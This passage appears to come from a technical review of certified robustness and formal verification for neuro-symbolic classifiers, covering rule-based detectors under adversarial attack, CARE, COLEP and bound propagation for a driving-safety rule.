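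| Detectors under attack | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 23.4 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| With rules | 78.9 | 62.3 | 52.3 | 35.9 |

The advantage shrinks from 56 to 13 points as more detectors come under attack. An attacker who alters a camera image changes the input of every detector that reads it, so the figures for attacks on 50 percent of detectors are probably a better guide to a real attack than those for 10 percent. The rules cannot block every attack. If an attacker turns "gorilla" into "chimpanzee", the animal is still a great ape, so the reading breaks no rule.

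With 10 percent of the detectors under attack, another 5.4 percent of the predictions with rules were provably stable but wrong. A certificate of stability therefore isn't enough for a safety monitor, which also has to be right on the original input.

In a second test, on stock-market news, Yang and colleagues attacked all the detectors by directly lowering their confidence in the top answer. The rules linked each day's price to the previous price and the reported change. When the attack lowered confidence by 0.5, the share of answers proved correct was 100 percent with rules and 94.7 percent without them. When it lowered confidence by 0.9, the share was 58.8 percent with rules and 38.4 percent without them.

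Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the exact reasoning step with a neural approximation in *CARE* so that the method could handle more rules. They used 1,590 rules to classify 50 kinds of animals and certified the complete system. At a distance of 2.0, *CARE* provably classified 61.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 36.0 percent for the best earlier method. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this distance equals changing every value in one of their images by about half a percent of the range.

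Much of this gain was present even without an attack. At distance zero, the earlier method classified 54 percent of the images correctly, and CARE classified 87 percent. Smoothing makes images harder to recognise, and the rules seem to correct many of the resulting errors. A single network trained on the same additional labels, but without reasoning, certified only 34 percent of images at a distance of 2.0, so the benefit did not come from the labels alone. On road signs, where the earlier methods were already accurate, Zhang and colleagues improved the certified result only from 83.3 to 84.4 percent at a distance of 0.4.

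COLEP returns a set of possible labels instead of one. It is based on *conformal prediction*, which uses separate labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right label with a chosen probability, here 90 percent. An attack can break this guarantee because the attacked inputs no longer resemble those examples. COLEP restores the guarantee by allowing for the worst change to an input within a given distance. Its road-sign version has 28 rules about shape, border colour and content.

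Kang and colleagues did attack the complete system, including its rules, with a method that repeats the gradient step. COLEP's sets still contained the right label more than 90 percent of the time, while ordinary conformal prediction fell below that level. COLEP's sets were also smaller than those of an earlier certified method without rules. But when a monitor has only two possible verdicts, "compliant" and "violation", a set with both always contains the right one and leaves someone else to decide between them.

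All these certificates cover the final label or set of labels. They don't guarantee that the detectors read every feature correctly.

### Proving that the output will obey a rule

Formal verification analyses the trained network itself, without adding noise to its inputs. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind NeSyA, applies it to a network and its rules together. The aim is to prove that, for a given input, changing each pixel by up to ε can never move the output across a threshold.

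Their driving example has two networks that read the same image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Knowledge compilation turns it into

P(rule holds) = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car),

where each word stands for a probability and those of "brake" and "accelerate" add up to 1.

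The method passes a lower and an upper bound through every calculation. If a neuron computes 2*x* − 3*y*, with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds for the network's outputs. Suppose they are 0.6 to 0.8 for "brake", 0.2 to 0.4 for "accelerate", 0.5 to 0.7 for "red" and 0.7 to 0.9 for "car". The compiled rule contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the same procedure continues through it:

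- lower bound: 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606
- upper bound: 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.860

The lower bound is above 0.5, so no permitted change can make the system more likely to break the rule than to obey it. The computed range is wider than the true range, 0.612 to 0.830, because the method doesn't account for the probabilities of "brake" and "accelerate" adding up to 1. Such errors can only widen the range, so the method never certifies an unsafe input, though it may fail to certify a safe one.

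Exact bounds are much harder to compute, even when the network's output bounds are known. The extreme values of the rule's probability lie at combinations where every symbol has either its lowest or its highest probability. With 20 symbols there are more than a million such combinations, and each requires a weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues show that the general problem is NP^#P-hard, meaning it combines a hard search with a hard counting problem. Compiling the rule once removes the repeated counting but not the search.

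They first tested the method on adding handwritten digits and compared it with a version that uses an exact solver for the rule. The table gives the percentage of test cases for which each version proved that the sum would stay correct under any change of up to 0.001 per pixel.

| Digits added | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver for the rule | 90.6 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| Bounds only | 90.6 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 76.7 |

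The faster method lost little precision. The solver did not finish any case in 72 hours with five digits and changes of up to 0.01. Marabou, an exact verification tool, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

The second test used 3,143 frames from *ROAD-R*, chosen because the car's behaviour in them followed the rule. The two networks were 97.2 and 96.3 percent accurate on the test frames. Verification took less than a tenth of a second per frame.

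| Largest change per pixel | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames certified (%) | 96.8 | 92.7 | 82.6 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

These changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, so the largest change in the table is a quarter of one level. A result of zero may mean only that the bounds became too wide, so it does not show that an attack exists. Manginas and colleagues expect training the networks for verification to allow much larger changes.

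The digit test certifies that the predicted sum is correct, but the driving test certifies only that the networks' outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose a frame shows a red light, but the networks give 0.1 for "red", 0.1 for "car" and 0.9 for "accelerate". The rule then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83. A proof that this probability stays above 0.5 would be correct even though the car is about to run the light.

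### Verification over time

Neither test contains a temporal module. Manginas and colleagues describe one earlier method, by Akintunde and colleagues (2020), that verifies properties over time for groups of agents that combine neural perception with written control logic. But it relies on an exact solver, which limits it to small networks, and it cannot handle probabilistic reasoning like NeSyA's.

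An automaton's update also consists of additions and multiplications, so an engineer could in principle attach several steps of it to the network and compute bounds in the same way. But the bounds widen with every step. Suppose a rule requires *p* at every step, and verification shows that the probability of *p* stays between 0.95 and 0.99 each time. After 20 steps, the probability of compliance could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.82, so the verdict remains uncertain. To guarantee a probability above one half, the lower bound at each step would have to be at least 0.966.
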